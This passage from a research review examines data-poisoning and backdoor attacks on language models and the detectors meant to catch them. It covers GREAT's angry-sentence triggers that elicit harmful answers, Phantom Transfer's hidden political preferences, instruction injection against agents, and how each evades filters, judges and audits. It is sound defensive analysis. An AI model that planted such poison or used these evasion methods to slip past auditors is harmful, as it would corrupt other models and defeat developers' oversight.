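| Five fake system messages | 80.7% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| Five with control tokens or safety language | 78.7% | 82.2% | 82.6% | 9.2% |

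CLASP almost never confused a malicious insertion with a harmless one when the strings were familiar. It also did well on unfamiliar strings, except for the last group, which mixes special control tokens with talk of redaction and safety and is least like the other ten strings.

These figures somewhat overstate how well CLASP detects new strings. When the researchers left one string out of training, the test data still contained the 14 familiar ones, so the 96.9% average only partly measures detection of new strings. They also chose the best threshold for each test using the test data, including the unfamiliar strings. A defender facing a new attack would have to keep the old threshold, and CLASP tends to give unfamiliar strings lower scores. All 15 strings were handwritten, and nobody adapted them to evade the detector.

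As with splitting a contract into pieces, judging a document by its most suspicious token lets false alarms add up. At the threshold that was best for single tokens, CLASP wrongly flagged about 0.02% of ordinary ones. Over 1,268 tokens, that amounts to roughly one false alarm for every four résumés. The best threshold for whole documents was therefore much stricter, at 0.98 instead of 0.36, and a filter for long web pages would need a stricter one still.

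Token labels also let a filter remove part of a document and keep the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tried this on pretraining data, to keep a model from learning medicine. With the largest models, removing tokens slowed the learning of medicine as much as cutting the computing power for training by a factor of more than 7,000. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a factor of about 30. The models trained on token-filtered data were just as good at the subjects they were supposed to learn.

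That experiment dealt with unwanted knowledge that nobody was trying to hide. For poison, cutting out tokens is riskier than discarding the document, because any part of the poisoned passage that the detector misses stays in the training data. CLASP would often miss parts of unfamiliar strings. When the five direct commands were missing from CLASP's training data, it found only 69% of their tokens, though it caught 93% of the documents. If clean text is plentiful, a defender could use token scores to find suspicious documents and discard them entirely.

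### Judging a sentence by its surroundings

Surrounding text can also help a detector. A request to send money to a new account is normal in an email about an unpaid invoice but strange in a hotel review. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents a detector based on this idea, called context-aware detection (CAD). It checks one sentence at a time and removes any it classifies as malicious before an AI agent processes the text.

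CAD represents each sentence $s_j$ by two lists of numbers. Let $\phi$ be a ready-made model that turns a text into such a list, $q$ the user's request, $s$ the document and $s_{-j}$ the document without the sentence. The two lists are

$$\phi(s_j) \quad\text{and}\quad \phi([q;s]) - \phi([q;s_{-j}])$$

where the brackets mean that one text follows the other. The first list describes the sentence alone. The second describes how much the whole text changes when the sentence is added, which should be little if the sentence fits in. A small neural network takes both lists and estimates the probability that the sentence is malicious.

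The researchers trained the network on synthetic documents about banking, office chat and travel. They inserted malicious instructions at random sentence boundaries so that the network could not rely on position. They then trained further versions of the network on the same instructions rewritten by a language model in seven styles, including polite prose, invented dialogue and comments in computer code, and varied how much weight these rewrites had in training.

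CAD was tested in front of an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, using two collections of tasks, AgentDojo and the more complex AgentDyn. The attacker was another language model that repeatedly reworded each instruction to get past the defence. In the table, "completed" is the share of tasks the agent finished when there was no attack, and the attack success rate (ASR) is measured over attacked runs.

| Defence | AgentDojo: completed | AgentDojo: ASR | AgentDyn: completed | AgentDyn: ASR |
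|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| CAD without rewrites | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| CAD, rewrites weighted 0.5% | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| CAD, rewrites weighted 1% | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| CAD, rewrites weighted 5% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| CAD, rewrites weighted 10% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

On AgentDojo, most of the drop in attack success rate came before training on rewrites. CAD alone cut the rate from 52.5% to 8.0%, while the best of six other filters cut it to 16.0%. Training on rewrites then lowered CAD's rate further, even though the attacker's wording was not in the training data.

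Using rewrites also led to more false positives. Liu and colleagues do not give a false positive rate for sentences, but the "completed" columns involve no attack, so a drop there means that CAD was removing harmless text that the agent needed. On AgentDojo, reducing the ASR to zero lowered task completion by 16 points compared with CAD without rewrites. On AgentDyn, heavier use of rewrites left the agent unable to finish any tasks, which also made it of little use to an attacker.

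The AgentDyn figures are unreliable, though. Without any rewrites, task completion fell from 36.7% to 23.3% when CAD's threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75. A higher threshold should make CAD remove fewer sentences and so let the agent complete more tasks, not fewer. Part of the apparent loss from the first row of rewrites may therefore be noise.

Liu and colleagues also tested CAD without the surrounding text in its input. This changed little on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 36.7% to 16.7%, and the ASR against the adapting attacker fell from 8.6% to 4.9%. Without the surrounding text, CAD removed more harmful and harmless text alike. Context seems to have helped mainly by keeping CAD from removing harmless sentences, which would matter a great deal in a training set where nearly all of the text is harmless.

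A filter for training data would not have a user's request to work with. When the researchers removed only the request, the agent completed 28.3% of AgentDyn tasks and the ASR was 7.5%, so the document alone still supplied useful context. But CAD can only keep or remove whole sentences. If an attacker adds malicious content to a sentence that belongs in the document, removing that sentence also removes the legitimate content. CAD was not trained for this kind of blending either, since the researchers had told the language model to change the style of each instruction without making it fit the surrounding document.

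## Emotional triggers and three levels of defender knowledge

Most of the experiments so far kept the defender's knowledge fixed and varied the poison or its surroundings. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead used one kind of poison and had three auditors search for it, each with more information about the attack than the one before. Detection improved as the information increased, yet the researchers conclude that the poison "remains difficult to detect". Whether this conclusion is fair depends on how much a test of stealth should let the defender know.

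### Angry sentences in preference data

Developers often train chatbots on preference data. Each item has a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. The chatbot learns to answer more like the preferred examples. In GREAT, the triggers are varied angry sentences attached to violent requests, and the labels favour harmful answers. The attacker wants a chatbot that helps with such requests when the user sounds angry and otherwise behaves normally.

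GREAT is an alternative to an older trigger, "SUDO", a fixed rare token from Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. In a test on 50 samples, adding an angry sentence raised perplexity by 2.7%, while adding SUDO raised it by 59%. Defenders can also search for a fixed token. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* makes the same point about fixed phrases and sentence structures, which it calls "concrete handles" for defences.

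Anger is still easy to recognise. Three people checked 470 of the trigger sentences, with GPT-5 settling the unclear cases, and about 97% met the criterion for anger. This helps a defender less if clean prompts are often angry too. Dutta and colleagues don't report how many are, and their claims about it conflict. They argue that angry language often accompanies violent requests in real life, which would help the triggers blend in, but in their theoretical analysis they assume that clean preference data contains fewer emotionally intense texts, which would make the triggers stand out.

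### Six standard defences

Dutta and colleagues first tried six existing defences on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Three filter the data before training. ONION looks for words that don't fit, while Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering look for samples whose numerical representations set them apart. The other three work on the poisoned model. BEEAR tries to remove the backdoor through further training, WAG averages the model's weights with those of another model, and CleanGen compares the poisoned model's output with a clean model's as the text is generated.

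Dutta and colleagues plot the true and false positive rates of the defences that screen inputs, and describe these defences as ineffective. On angry sentences that were not in the training data, the attack success rate was 75.8% with no defence and between 70.5% and 75.2% with five of the six defences. WAG, which they call only marginally effective, lowered it to 53.2%.

These ASRs are a poor measure of how much poison the filters caught. With 1% of the data poisoned instead of 10%, the attack still had an ASR of 56.0% on the same model, so a filter could remove 90% of the poison and leave an ASR above 50%. Similarly, in one case WeDef caught 96% of the poison but barely weakened the attack.

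They also need a baseline, because even a clean model may give some harmful answers to violent requests, and the study doesn't report how many. The nearest substitute is the model poisoned with SUDO, which had no angry triggers in its training. It gave harmful answers to 41.5% of violent requests when they contained an unfamiliar trigger, apparently drawn from the same set of angry sentences. Against that baseline, WAG removed about 23 of the 34 percentage points that GREAT had added, or two-thirds. A clean model's rate could well be lower, which would make WAG's share smaller, because the SUDO model had also learned from labels that favoured harmful answers. WAG is also an odd defence here, because it needed a second copy of the model trained on the clean version of the data, and a developer who had that copy could use it instead.

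The researchers set ONION's threshold using 50 clean and 50 poisoned examples, so this defence did use labelled poison, but only to choose a single number. Unlike WeDef, none of the six defences checks the labels, even though every poisoned item in GREAT has a label that prefers the harmful answer. A defender could start by looking for such labels, although ordinary labelling mistakes would cause false alarms.

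### The three auditors

For the main test, Dutta and colleagues mixed 50 poisoned samples with 450 clean ones from a public preference dataset, 250 from its helpfulness subset and 200 from its harmlessness subset. All three auditors used the same language model, GPT-5.2, and labeled each sample "clean" or "poison". Only their instructions were meant to differ.

| Auditor | What it was meant to know | What its published instructions contain |
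|---|---|---|
| Generic | How backdoors usually look | Use existing knowledge of backdoors |
| Distribution-aware | Also that the triggers are emotional | The same text as for the generic auditor |
| Oracle | Also the triggers' linguistic signs | Look for angry language that doesn't fit the request, sudden shifts of tone, hashtags and emojis |

The true positive rate rose and the false positive rate fell as the defender's intended knowledge increased. The paper plots both rates, but its text reports only the direction of the changes.

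The result for the middle level, the distribution-aware auditor, is doubtful. The paper prints the same instructions for this auditor as for the generic one, word for word, and they don't mention anger or emotion. If GPT-5.2 received those instructions, any difference between the two auditors is due to chance. The paper may have printed the wrong text, but until someone clarifies this, only the comparison between the generic auditor and the oracle is worth relying on.

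The test was also small. Each poisoned sample counts for two percentage points of TPR, and a TPR near 50% has a standard deviation of about seven points, so small differences between auditors could easily be due to chance.

The oracle's instructions rely on a weakness in how the researchers built the poison. They paired angry sentences with requests at random, so the two are often unrelated. In one of the paper's examples, a request for help planning a robbery ends with a sarcastic remark about finals suddenly moving offline. A careful reader who had never heard of backdoors could notice the mismatch, but might miss it after reading many samples.

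Even the oracle had incomplete and partly inaccurate information about the attack. Its instructions describe an emotional preface to a neutral task, but in GREAT the angry sentence comes after the request, and the request is violent. The instructions also don't mention that the labels favour harmful answers. An auditor that followed them closely might flag an angry customer's harmless question and miss a violent request followed by an angry sentence.

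More importantly, these auditors worked only from written descriptions, with no training on the labelled examples that an informed defender can produce. A description leaves out whatever its writer failed to notice, such as a phrase overused by the model that wrote the triggers. A fine-tuned classifier could learn such patterns and so might do much better than the oracle, but the study can't show by how much.

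Dutta and colleagues already have the material for that test, with 4,700 angry sentences for training and 560 for testing. A defender could train a classifier on poison made from the first set and test it on poison made from the second. As in the CLASP test, the clean examples would need harmless text inserted in the same place, in this case calm, irrelevant sentences. They would also need to include real complaints from angry users, which a developer would least like to discard by mistake.

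### Should the defender know the attack?

Dutta and colleagues consider detection of the oracle's kind impractical at scale, despite its better results. Finding the signs in the oracle's instructions took manual inspection and knowledge of how they had made the triggers, and they argue that a real defender would have neither. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) takes a similar position on finished models, holding that meaningful backdoor detection must work under practical conditions, "making no assumptions about the trigger or backdoor behavior".

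Computer security has a long tradition of assuming that the opponent knows the method. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy has learned how it works, so that only the key needs to be secret. Methods leak, and people who rely on keeping theirs secret often find out too late. In data poisoning the attacker is the one with something to hide, so anyone who claims that a published attack is stealthy must assume that defenders have read about it. This assumption is realistic for GREAT, because its code and trigger data have been released. A developer who worries about this attack can produce labelled examples of it today.

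But a developer who knows every published attack may still not know which one is in the data. Suppose each of the 65 papers that Fendley and colleagues reviewed described one attack, and the developer ran a separate detector for each, with an FPR of 1%. If the detectors' errors were independent, together they would flag 48% of the clean data. One classifier trained on all the attacks might avoid many of these false positives, but its task would be harder than recognising only angry sentences.

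The attacker's choice of emotion is also something like a secret key. Dutta and colleagues made a second set of triggers that express fear, with only minor changes to their procedure, and the attack worked about as well. A classifier trained on anger might miss fear, as some of the advertisement classifiers missed styles they had not been trained on. It might still work if it had learned to notice sentences that don't belong to the request, but an attacker who had read about the oracle could write angry sentences that fit. Nobody has tested either case.

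Microsoft's standard involves more assumptions than it appears to. Microsoft's own method relies on three signs that its researchers observed in backdoored models, and an attack that didn't produce those signs could escape detection. Khaddaj and colleagues concluded that every defence has to assume something, so in practice a defender has to choose which assumptions to accept.

Both sides are partly right because they are answering different questions. The tests of the generic auditor and the six defences show how well today's filters would stop GREAT, and the results are discouraging. The study's own trend runs against its conclusion that poisoned texts are hard to tell from clean ones, and the strongest test is missing. Its evidence supports the narrower claim that GREAT is hard to detect for a defender who doesn't know about it.

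Researchers can report results for several levels of defender knowledge, as GREAT does, instead of choosing one in advance. *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* also gives its auditors more information in stages, but the auditors examine finished models that secretly favour a politician, not the training data.

### A topic-based attack that no detector knew about

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, from September 2026, bases its claim of stealth entirely on the lower end of this scale. It studies companies that fine-tune a model on questions and answers from the public. The attacker contributes samples about particular topics so that the fine-tuned model will reveal other people's questions.

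To test detection, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned samples with 5,040 benign ones about mathematics. They ran three anomaly detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK) on the requests alone, the responses alone and the two together. They also had a language model judge whether each request-response pair was suitable for training. They gave none of these methods any information about what the attack looked like. However, they set the anomaly detectors to flag the most unusual 2% of texts, which was an advantage because it matches the true share of poison.

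The table shows the best result for CVDD and DATE, and the result for the judge. The counts are calculated from the reported precision and TPR. They cover distinct texts because the researchers removed duplicates before running the anomaly detectors.

| Detector | Text examined | Poisoned texts | Caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Responses | 98 | 38 | 65 | 37.8% |
| DATE | Requests | 5 | 2 | about 99 | 3.8% |
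| Language-model judge | Pairs | 98 | 4 | about 230 | 2.4% |

CVDD had the best F1 of any detector and caught 38 of the 98 poisoned responses. The researchers cite its F1 as evidence that the poison is stealthy, and CVDD did miss most of the poison, but flagging 2% of the responses at random would have caught only about two. CVDD's TPR was 39% and its FPR about 1.3%, for a balanced accuracy of roughly 69%. By the accuracy formula from the first section, the total variation distance between poisoned and benign responses is at least about 0.37, allowing for some luck in picking the best of nine settings. A detector built without knowledge of the attack had therefore already found a considerable difference.

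Poisoned responses differ from benign ones because the poisoned request is for a question, so the response is a question instead of a solution to a problem.

Removing duplicates left only five poisoned requests in the second row, because all 100 follow one template and cover five topics, with 20 samples on each. DATE flagged two of the five, which represented 40 of the 100 poisoned samples. If the researchers had counted samples instead of distinct texts, DATE's F1 would have been about 33% instead of 3.8%. Removing duplicates also removed what may have been the clearest clue in the dataset, the repetition of the same five requests 20 times each.

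The judge's failure is better evidence of stealth. It flagged about 4% of the poisoned pairs and nearly 5% of the benign ones, so it did no better than chance. Its instructions covered safety, privacy and whether the response addressed the request, but not poisoning. However, the judge was also told that the dataset was for solving mathematical or coding problems, and that it should consider what each pair was doing and not just its mathematical vocabulary. Supplying a new question on request doesn't solve a problem, so a strict reading of the instructions would have excluded the poisoned pairs. The judge still passed 94 of the 98 poisoned pairs.

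The study has no equivalent of GREAT's oracle and no classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison. Such a classifier would probably catch all of these samples, since even a text search for their shared template would find them. The researchers made another version of the poison, in which a chatbot writes the questions and the requests are worded slightly differently, but they tried their filters only on the first version. A more useful test would train a classifier on one version and test it on the other. This would show whether the classifier had learned the template or the unusual exchange, in which a request for a question gets a question in return.

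## Poison that a fully informed classifier could not filter out

Draganov and colleagues ran the test that GREAT lacks. They told a language model judge exactly how their attack, Phantom Transfer, works, and trained a classifier on labelled examples of the poison. Neither reliably stopped the attack. They conclude that filtering fails "even if you know precisely how the poison was placed" in the data. This is a stronger claim of stealth than any discussed so far.

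### Ordinary answers with a hidden preference

The poison is a set of questions and answers for fine-tuning a chatbot. The questions come from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. The researchers told a language model to answer briefly and to favour a target: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that another model rated as even slightly favourable to it. The rest looks like data for teaching a chatbot to be concise. In one sample from the UK dataset, the user asks what an API is and the answer is "A software intermediary."

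Models fine-tuned on these answers still pick up the preference. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 50 questions, such as requests to name a favourite country, that the model answers with the target. It averaged 51% over 32 training runs on poisoned data and 0.25% over 32 runs on clean data. The same teachers wrote the clean answers, with the same instruction to be brief, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising a teacher's usual prose.

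Phantom Transfer grew out of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They found that when a model with a preference for owls generated strings of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. The effect almost disappeared when the two models were of different kinds, but Phantom Transfer works across kinds, for instance from Google's Gemma-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This should encourage defenders, if a detector can learn whatever the attacked model learns.

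### Control tests

The researchers first tested their filters on poison that was easier to detect. One filter looks for words that are far more common in the suspect data than in a reference collection. It caught 100% of the poisoned samples, with no false alarms, when the backdoor's trigger was a made-up word. It caught none of them in another team's dataset about Israeli dishes, where an informed judge caught them all.

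A further check used two attacks that Davies and colleagues designed in 2025 to show the limits of "pointwise" defences, which judge each sample separately. Both attacks hide information in harmless-looking answers. In one, a multiple-choice question appears inside a forum discussion, and the last message asks only for the name of a flower. The choice among four flowers encodes the answer to the question. Any of the four is a reasonable reply, so the code becomes visible only across many samples, as the same flower keeps appearing with the same answer letter. The other attack hides the answer in the wording of a verdict on whether the question is malicious.

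Draganov and colleagues rebuilt both attacks with harmless questions and gave an informed judge the code. For each attack, the judge flagged all 1,035 encoded samples and none of 1,035 clean ones.

This was an easy test, however, because the clean samples were ordinary multiple-choice questions answered with a letter, so the judge could have separated the two groups by their layout. A harder test would use the same forum discussions for the clean samples, with a flower picked at random. A judge without the code could then only guess. A judge that knew the code and could answer the questions would still catch every encoded sample, but it would also flag a quarter of the clean ones (an FPR of 25%), because a random flower would match the code that often.

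### The informed judge

For Phantom Transfer, the judge received the target, the method, the teacher's name and some examples of openly favourable answers. It flagged only 1.4% of the poisoned samples for Catholicism, 2.3% for Reagan, 2.8% for Stalin and 5.8% for the UK. Even with no clean samples flagged, its balanced accuracy would be at most 53%. A judge given neither the method nor the target flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned samples. The word-frequency filters flagged 4% to 5%, whether or not the researchers had tuned them to the poison. The untuned filter also flagged 3.6% of the clean answers.

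Some of the samples the informed judge flagged contain faint traces of the target. In the UK data, these traces include "Tea. Rain." as two examples of a liquid, the British spelling "optimisation", and the equation of a line written as $y = mx + c$, where American textbooks usually use $b$ instead of $c$.

The rates are low partly because of how the researchers made the data. Before these tests, they gave GPT-5.1-mini an explanation of the attack, had it rate every sample three times for signs of the preference, and discarded any sample that ever scored above zero. The informed judge was also GPT-5.1-mini, so it was searching samples that the same model had already passed three times. A real attacker could filter samples this way too, much as Kim and colleagues used their own classifier to select the advertisements it was least likely to detect. But these results are weak evidence about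 other judges. The perfect scores on the encoded answers came from a different model, GPT-5, which the researchers don't report trying on Phantom Transfer.

### The trained classifier

The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a language model, to sort samples into five classes, one for clean text and one for each of the four targets. According to the paper's appendix, they used 12,000 samples per class, with 80% for training and 10% for testing. The classifier was right 40% of the time. The main text gives an accuracy of about 30% and 2,000 samples per class, so it may describe an earlier version. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and with about 6,000 test samples, it can't explain either accuracy.

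The paper has no confusion matrix, the table that would show which classes the classifier mistook for which. But its F1 score on the clean class, 38%, is enough to work out how well it separated clean samples from poisoned ones. Let $r$ be the share of clean samples that it labelled clean, and $u$ the share of poisoned samples that it labelled clean. The test set had four poisoned samples for every clean one, so

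$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + 4u} = 0.38$$

This gives $u \approx 1.07r - 0.25$. Balanced accuracy is $(r + 1 - u)/2$, or about $0.625 - 0.03r$. Since $r$ can't exceed 1 and $u$ can't be negative, balanced accuracy must be between about 59% and 62%. For example, the classifier may have passed 38% of the clean samples and 16% of the poisoned ones, for a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 62%.

Draganov and colleagues then ran the classifier over a separate pool of poisoned samples for each target, kept only the samples it labeled clean, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on them. They report how many samples were left but not how many they started with, so the share removed is unknown. The control in the table is a dataset from which they removed 10% of the samples at random.

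| Target | Classifier's F1 on this class | Samples left by classifier | ASR, control | ASR after informed judge | ASR after classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 26% | 11,965 | 66% | 46% | 34% |
| Reagan | 35% | 7,549 | 78% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 60% | 9,346 | 59% | 55% | 0% |
| UK | 42% | 4,266 | 36% | 32% | 36% |

The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely. It also recognised this poison best, perhaps because admiration for Stalin gave the text a more distinctive vocabulary. The informed judge had flagged the clothing slogan "Forge Ahead" and a suggested password, "Vostok77".

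For the other targets, how well the classifier recognised the poison doesn't explain how much filtering lowered the ASR. The UK poison was the second easiest to recognise and had the fewest samples left after filtering, but its ASR did not change. The Catholicism poison was the hardest to recognise, yet its ASR fell by nearly half.

Noise probably accounts for some of this, because each ASR comes from one training run and about 50 questions. Removing the 1.4% of Catholicism samples that the judge flagged lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's ASR by 20 percentage points, but GPT-4.1's rose slightly, from 64% to 66%. Either those few samples strongly affected only one of the models, or an ASR can move 20 points by chance. If it can, the 22-point fall for Reagan might also be due to chance rather than the classifier.

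The datasets also differed in size. The control kept 90% of a collection built from 52,000 questions, but the classifier left fewer than 12,000 samples for every target. The researchers did not train a model on 9,346 randomly selected pro-Stalin samples, so having less data may have contributed to the fall to zero.

Changing the wording of the answers worked better than most of the filters. When the researchers had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer, the average ASR over all four targets and four trained models was 36%, compared with 56% for the control and 48% after filtering by the informed judge. Paraphrasing changed "Bin liners" to "Trash bags", for example. But the preference remained even after paraphrasing removed many such words, and the researchers say they still can't define what the poison is.

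### How much the classifier's failure proves

In the main experiments, every sample was poisoned, which makes the attack very hard to stop by filtering. A filter normally protects a model by lowering the share of poison in its training data. Here, even a filter that removed 95% of the samples would leave that share at 100%.

In this attack, the share of poisoned samples appears to matter more than their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as a mixture of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, whereas the backdoors of Souly and colleagues depended on the number of poisoned documents. The classifier might therefore be more useful on mixed data. If half of a dataset is poisoned and the classifier passes 38% of the clean samples and 16% of the poisoned ones, the share of poison falls from 50% to about 30%, but the developer loses 62% of the clean data.

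The researchers built a half-poisoned dataset for a backdoored version of the attack, in which the model favours Catholicism only when the user mentions Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped this version. The researchers don't report trying the classifier on it.

The paper calls the classifier "unrealistically strong" because it had information about the targets that real defenders don't have in advance. But it was also a fairly small model, and its task was harder than a filter's because it had to tell the four targets apart as well as separate poison from clean text. A larger classifier, or one trained only to separate clean text from a single kind of poison, might do better.

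The five-class result itself sets a minimum for what is possible. A rule that always answers "clean" is right on one class in five. To do better, a classifier has to recognise texts that are more probable under one of the poisoned sources, and the gain from each target can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between that target's samples and clean ones. If the accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{average TV} \geq \frac{5a - 1}{4}$$

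An accuracy of 40% implies an average TV of at least 0.25. The best possible detectors for the four targets would then have an average balanced accuracy of at least 62.5%, by the formula for the accuracy ceiling. If the accuracy were 30%, that minimum would be about 56%.

There is probably also a limit on how accurate any detector can be, because many of the questions have only one sensible short answer. The pro-Catholic teacher answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain, as would a clean teacher. If 60% of the questions were like this, the total variation distance (TV) could not exceed 0.40, and no detector could have a balanced accuracy above 70%.

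Poisoned answers to narrower questions may do less harm. In tests on Gemma-3, 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended questions produced an attack success rate above 50%, while the same number of answers to moderately open-ended questions produced a rate below 20%. Yet the attack was more successful when the open-ended samples were mixed with poisoned answers to narrow questions than when they were mixed with clean samples. Either the narrow answers carry some poison that nobody has identified, or clean answers counteract the poison in the open-ended ones.

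A classifier this weak on single samples could still show that a whole dataset is poisoned. If it passes 38% of clean samples, it will pass about 38 in a batch of 100, with a standard deviation of about five. In a batch of 100 poisoned samples drawn equally from the four targets, it will pass about 16, which is more than four standard deviations lower. Other values of $r$ consistent with the F1 score give a similar gap. If a supplier's dataset were wholly poisoned in this way, a defender could detect it after a few hundred samples, as long as they had comparable clean answers from the same teacher. Draganov and colleagues call their filters "dataset-level" because the filters use patterns across many samples to select which ones to remove. But the researchers judged each filter by which samples it removed, and did not test whether it could detect that the dataset as a whole was poisoned.

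### A proof that effective poison is detectable

Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict Phantom Transfer. It holds that anyone who effectively poisons a dataset makes the attack statistically detectable. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The dataset is for classification, with a finite set of labels.
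- The order of the items in the clean dataset carries no information, a property called exchangeability.
- The attacker alters existing items by adding a trigger and changing the label, and doesn't add new items.
- The defender has a known clean dataset to compare with the suspect one.

The proof also needs a definition of "effective", which it takes from a method called conformal prediction. For any input and possible label, the defender calculates a p-value, the share of examples that fit the model's expectations no better than this pair does. A low p-value means that the label is implausible. Suppose an attacker adds a small coloured square to photographs of military jets so that a model will label them as airliners. The p-values for a new photograph of a jet with the square might look like this:

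| Label | Model from clean data | Model from suspect data |
|---|---|---|
| Military jet | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Helicopter | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Airliner | 0.01 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the first model accepts "military jet" and "helicopter", and the second accepts only "airliner", so no label is acceptable to both. If the two datasets were independent and each was exchangeable, the probability of this would be at most $1 - (1 - 0.05)^2$, or 9.75%. If it happens on most inputs with the square, chance is a poor explanation.

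Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an input when the poisoned data makes the attacker's label the only plausible one and the clean data rules that label out. Their test checks for this disagreement, so an effective attack is detectable almost by definition, and the theorem mainly adds a limit on how often the disagreement would arise by chance. A harmless revision of the dataset that changed what a model learns could also produce the same disagreement.

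The method was tested only on images. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, with a patch as the trigger, it missed 1.2% of the poisoned test images and flagged 1.6% of the clean ones. On traffic signs, detection improved as the attack became more effective. At the lowest dose of poison, the attack succeeded on 1.5% of images and the method missed more than 99% of the poisoned ones. At a higher dose, the attack succeeded on 88% and the method missed 27%. When the attack succeeded almost every time, the method missed about 2%.

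Another experiment shows that a test can detect an attack without identifying the poisoned samples. In the Witches' Brew attack, the attacker makes tiny changes to a few training images so that the model will misclassify one target image, which the attacker doesn't change. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials, and the test missed 9% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 3%. A positive result shows that the two models disagree about the target image, but not which training images the attacker changed.

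The theorem is also compatible with the proof by Pichler and colleagues that no detector works against every unknown attack. The theorem covers only attacks that are effective by its definition, and the defender needs a clean dataset for training a comparison model and an input on which the attack works.

The theorem does not cover Phantom Transfer, because its models write free text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels, its main version has no trigger, and a developer who gets such a dataset from a supplier may have no clean version. The underlying idea still applies. GPT-4.1 named the UK for 44% of the favourite-country questions after fine-tuning on Gemma-3's pro-UK answers, and for 2% after fine-tuning on clean ones. Anyone who had both models and asked the right questions could tell that the datasets differed without finding a single suspicious sample.

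A developer who learns that a dataset is poisoned can reject it, but repairing it is harder. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) considers attackers who add mislabelled examples with a watermark. It proves that, under certain assumptions, filtering out those examples and training a model that resists the backdoor are nearly equivalent problems, so a developer who can't do one generally can't do the other.

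### Auditing the trained models

A defender can also examine the model after training. *Pick your Poison* (2023) defines detectability as a defender's ability to tell whether a model was trained on poisoned data, given the model and some trusted data but not the training set. Draganov and colleagues recommend that the field put more effort into this stage, but their own audits had mixed results.

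They used three methods to audit models trained to favour Reagan. Petri, an automated auditing program, has one language model question the audited model at length and another score the conversation. In a prefill audit, the auditor writes the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and the audited model completes it. The simplest method was to ask the model four direct questions, including what its favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay. GPT-5 judged the answers to the prefills and direct questions.

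The table shows the results of direct questioning. The last column is for the backdoored version of the attack, in which mentioning Reagan triggers the preference for Catholicism.

| Model | Judge found something wrong | Judge identified steering | Judge mentioned Reagan | Something wrong, backdoored version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
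| Gemma-3 | 100% | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The judge always found something wrong with the models that had no backdoor but rarely identified what, so it may have been reacting to something other than the preference. The paper describes the control only as an unpoisoned Gemma-3 model. If that model had not also been trained to answer in a few words, the poisoned models' abrupt replies could explain part of the difference. The results for OLMo-2 fit this explanation, because the judge always found a problem with that model but never identified steering or mentioned Reagan. A better control for each model would be a copy trained on the clean concise answers.

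Backdoored models were harder to catch because the direct questions contained nothing that would activate the preference. Only Gemma-3 was flagged much more often than the control, and the judge never identified a backdoor in the direct-questioning tests.

Petri did no better. With its standard instructions, it scored the models without a backdoor between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, and the unpoisoned model 4.3. Its scores for unusually positive sentiment were close to the minimum for every model. Telling Petri to look for favouritism raised Gemma-3's sentiment score to 2.2 but left the others at about 1.

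An auditor who guessed the topic could easily have detected the version without a trigger. When asked about its favourite president, GPT-4.1 named Reagan 84% of the time after training on Gemma-3's poisoned answers and never after training on the clean ones.

A routine test of ability might also have raised suspicion, without the developer having to guess the topic. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, after training on Gemma-3's clean answers, but between 23% and 36%, depending on the target, after training on its poisoned ones. The gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher, at 70% for clean answers and 56% to 63% for poisoned ones. A developer couldn't tell from the low scores that the model had a hidden preference, and without the clean version for comparison might blame the training on short answers. But the low scores suggest that the instruction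 to favour a target also made the teacher's answers worse in some way, which a better classifier could learn to detect.

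## Whether disguise weakens the poison

A model learns a hidden behaviour from whatever sets the poisoned samples apart from clean ones, and a detector needs such a difference too. An attacker who removes the difference to escape detection may leave the model with nothing to learn. This seems to have happened with the plain paraphrases of film reviews, which rarely worked even though readers seldom noticed them. Phantom Transfer, however, stayed effective while largely hidden.

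A short calculation shows how far this trade-off is unavoidable. If TV is the total variation distance between poisoned and clean text, it is possible to pair each poisoned sample with a clean one so that the two are identical with probability $1 - \text{TV}$. With $m$ independent poisoned samples, every pair matches with probability $(1-\text{TV})^m$. The training set is then the same as a clean one, and so is the resulting model. Poisoning can therefore raise the rate of any behaviour by at most

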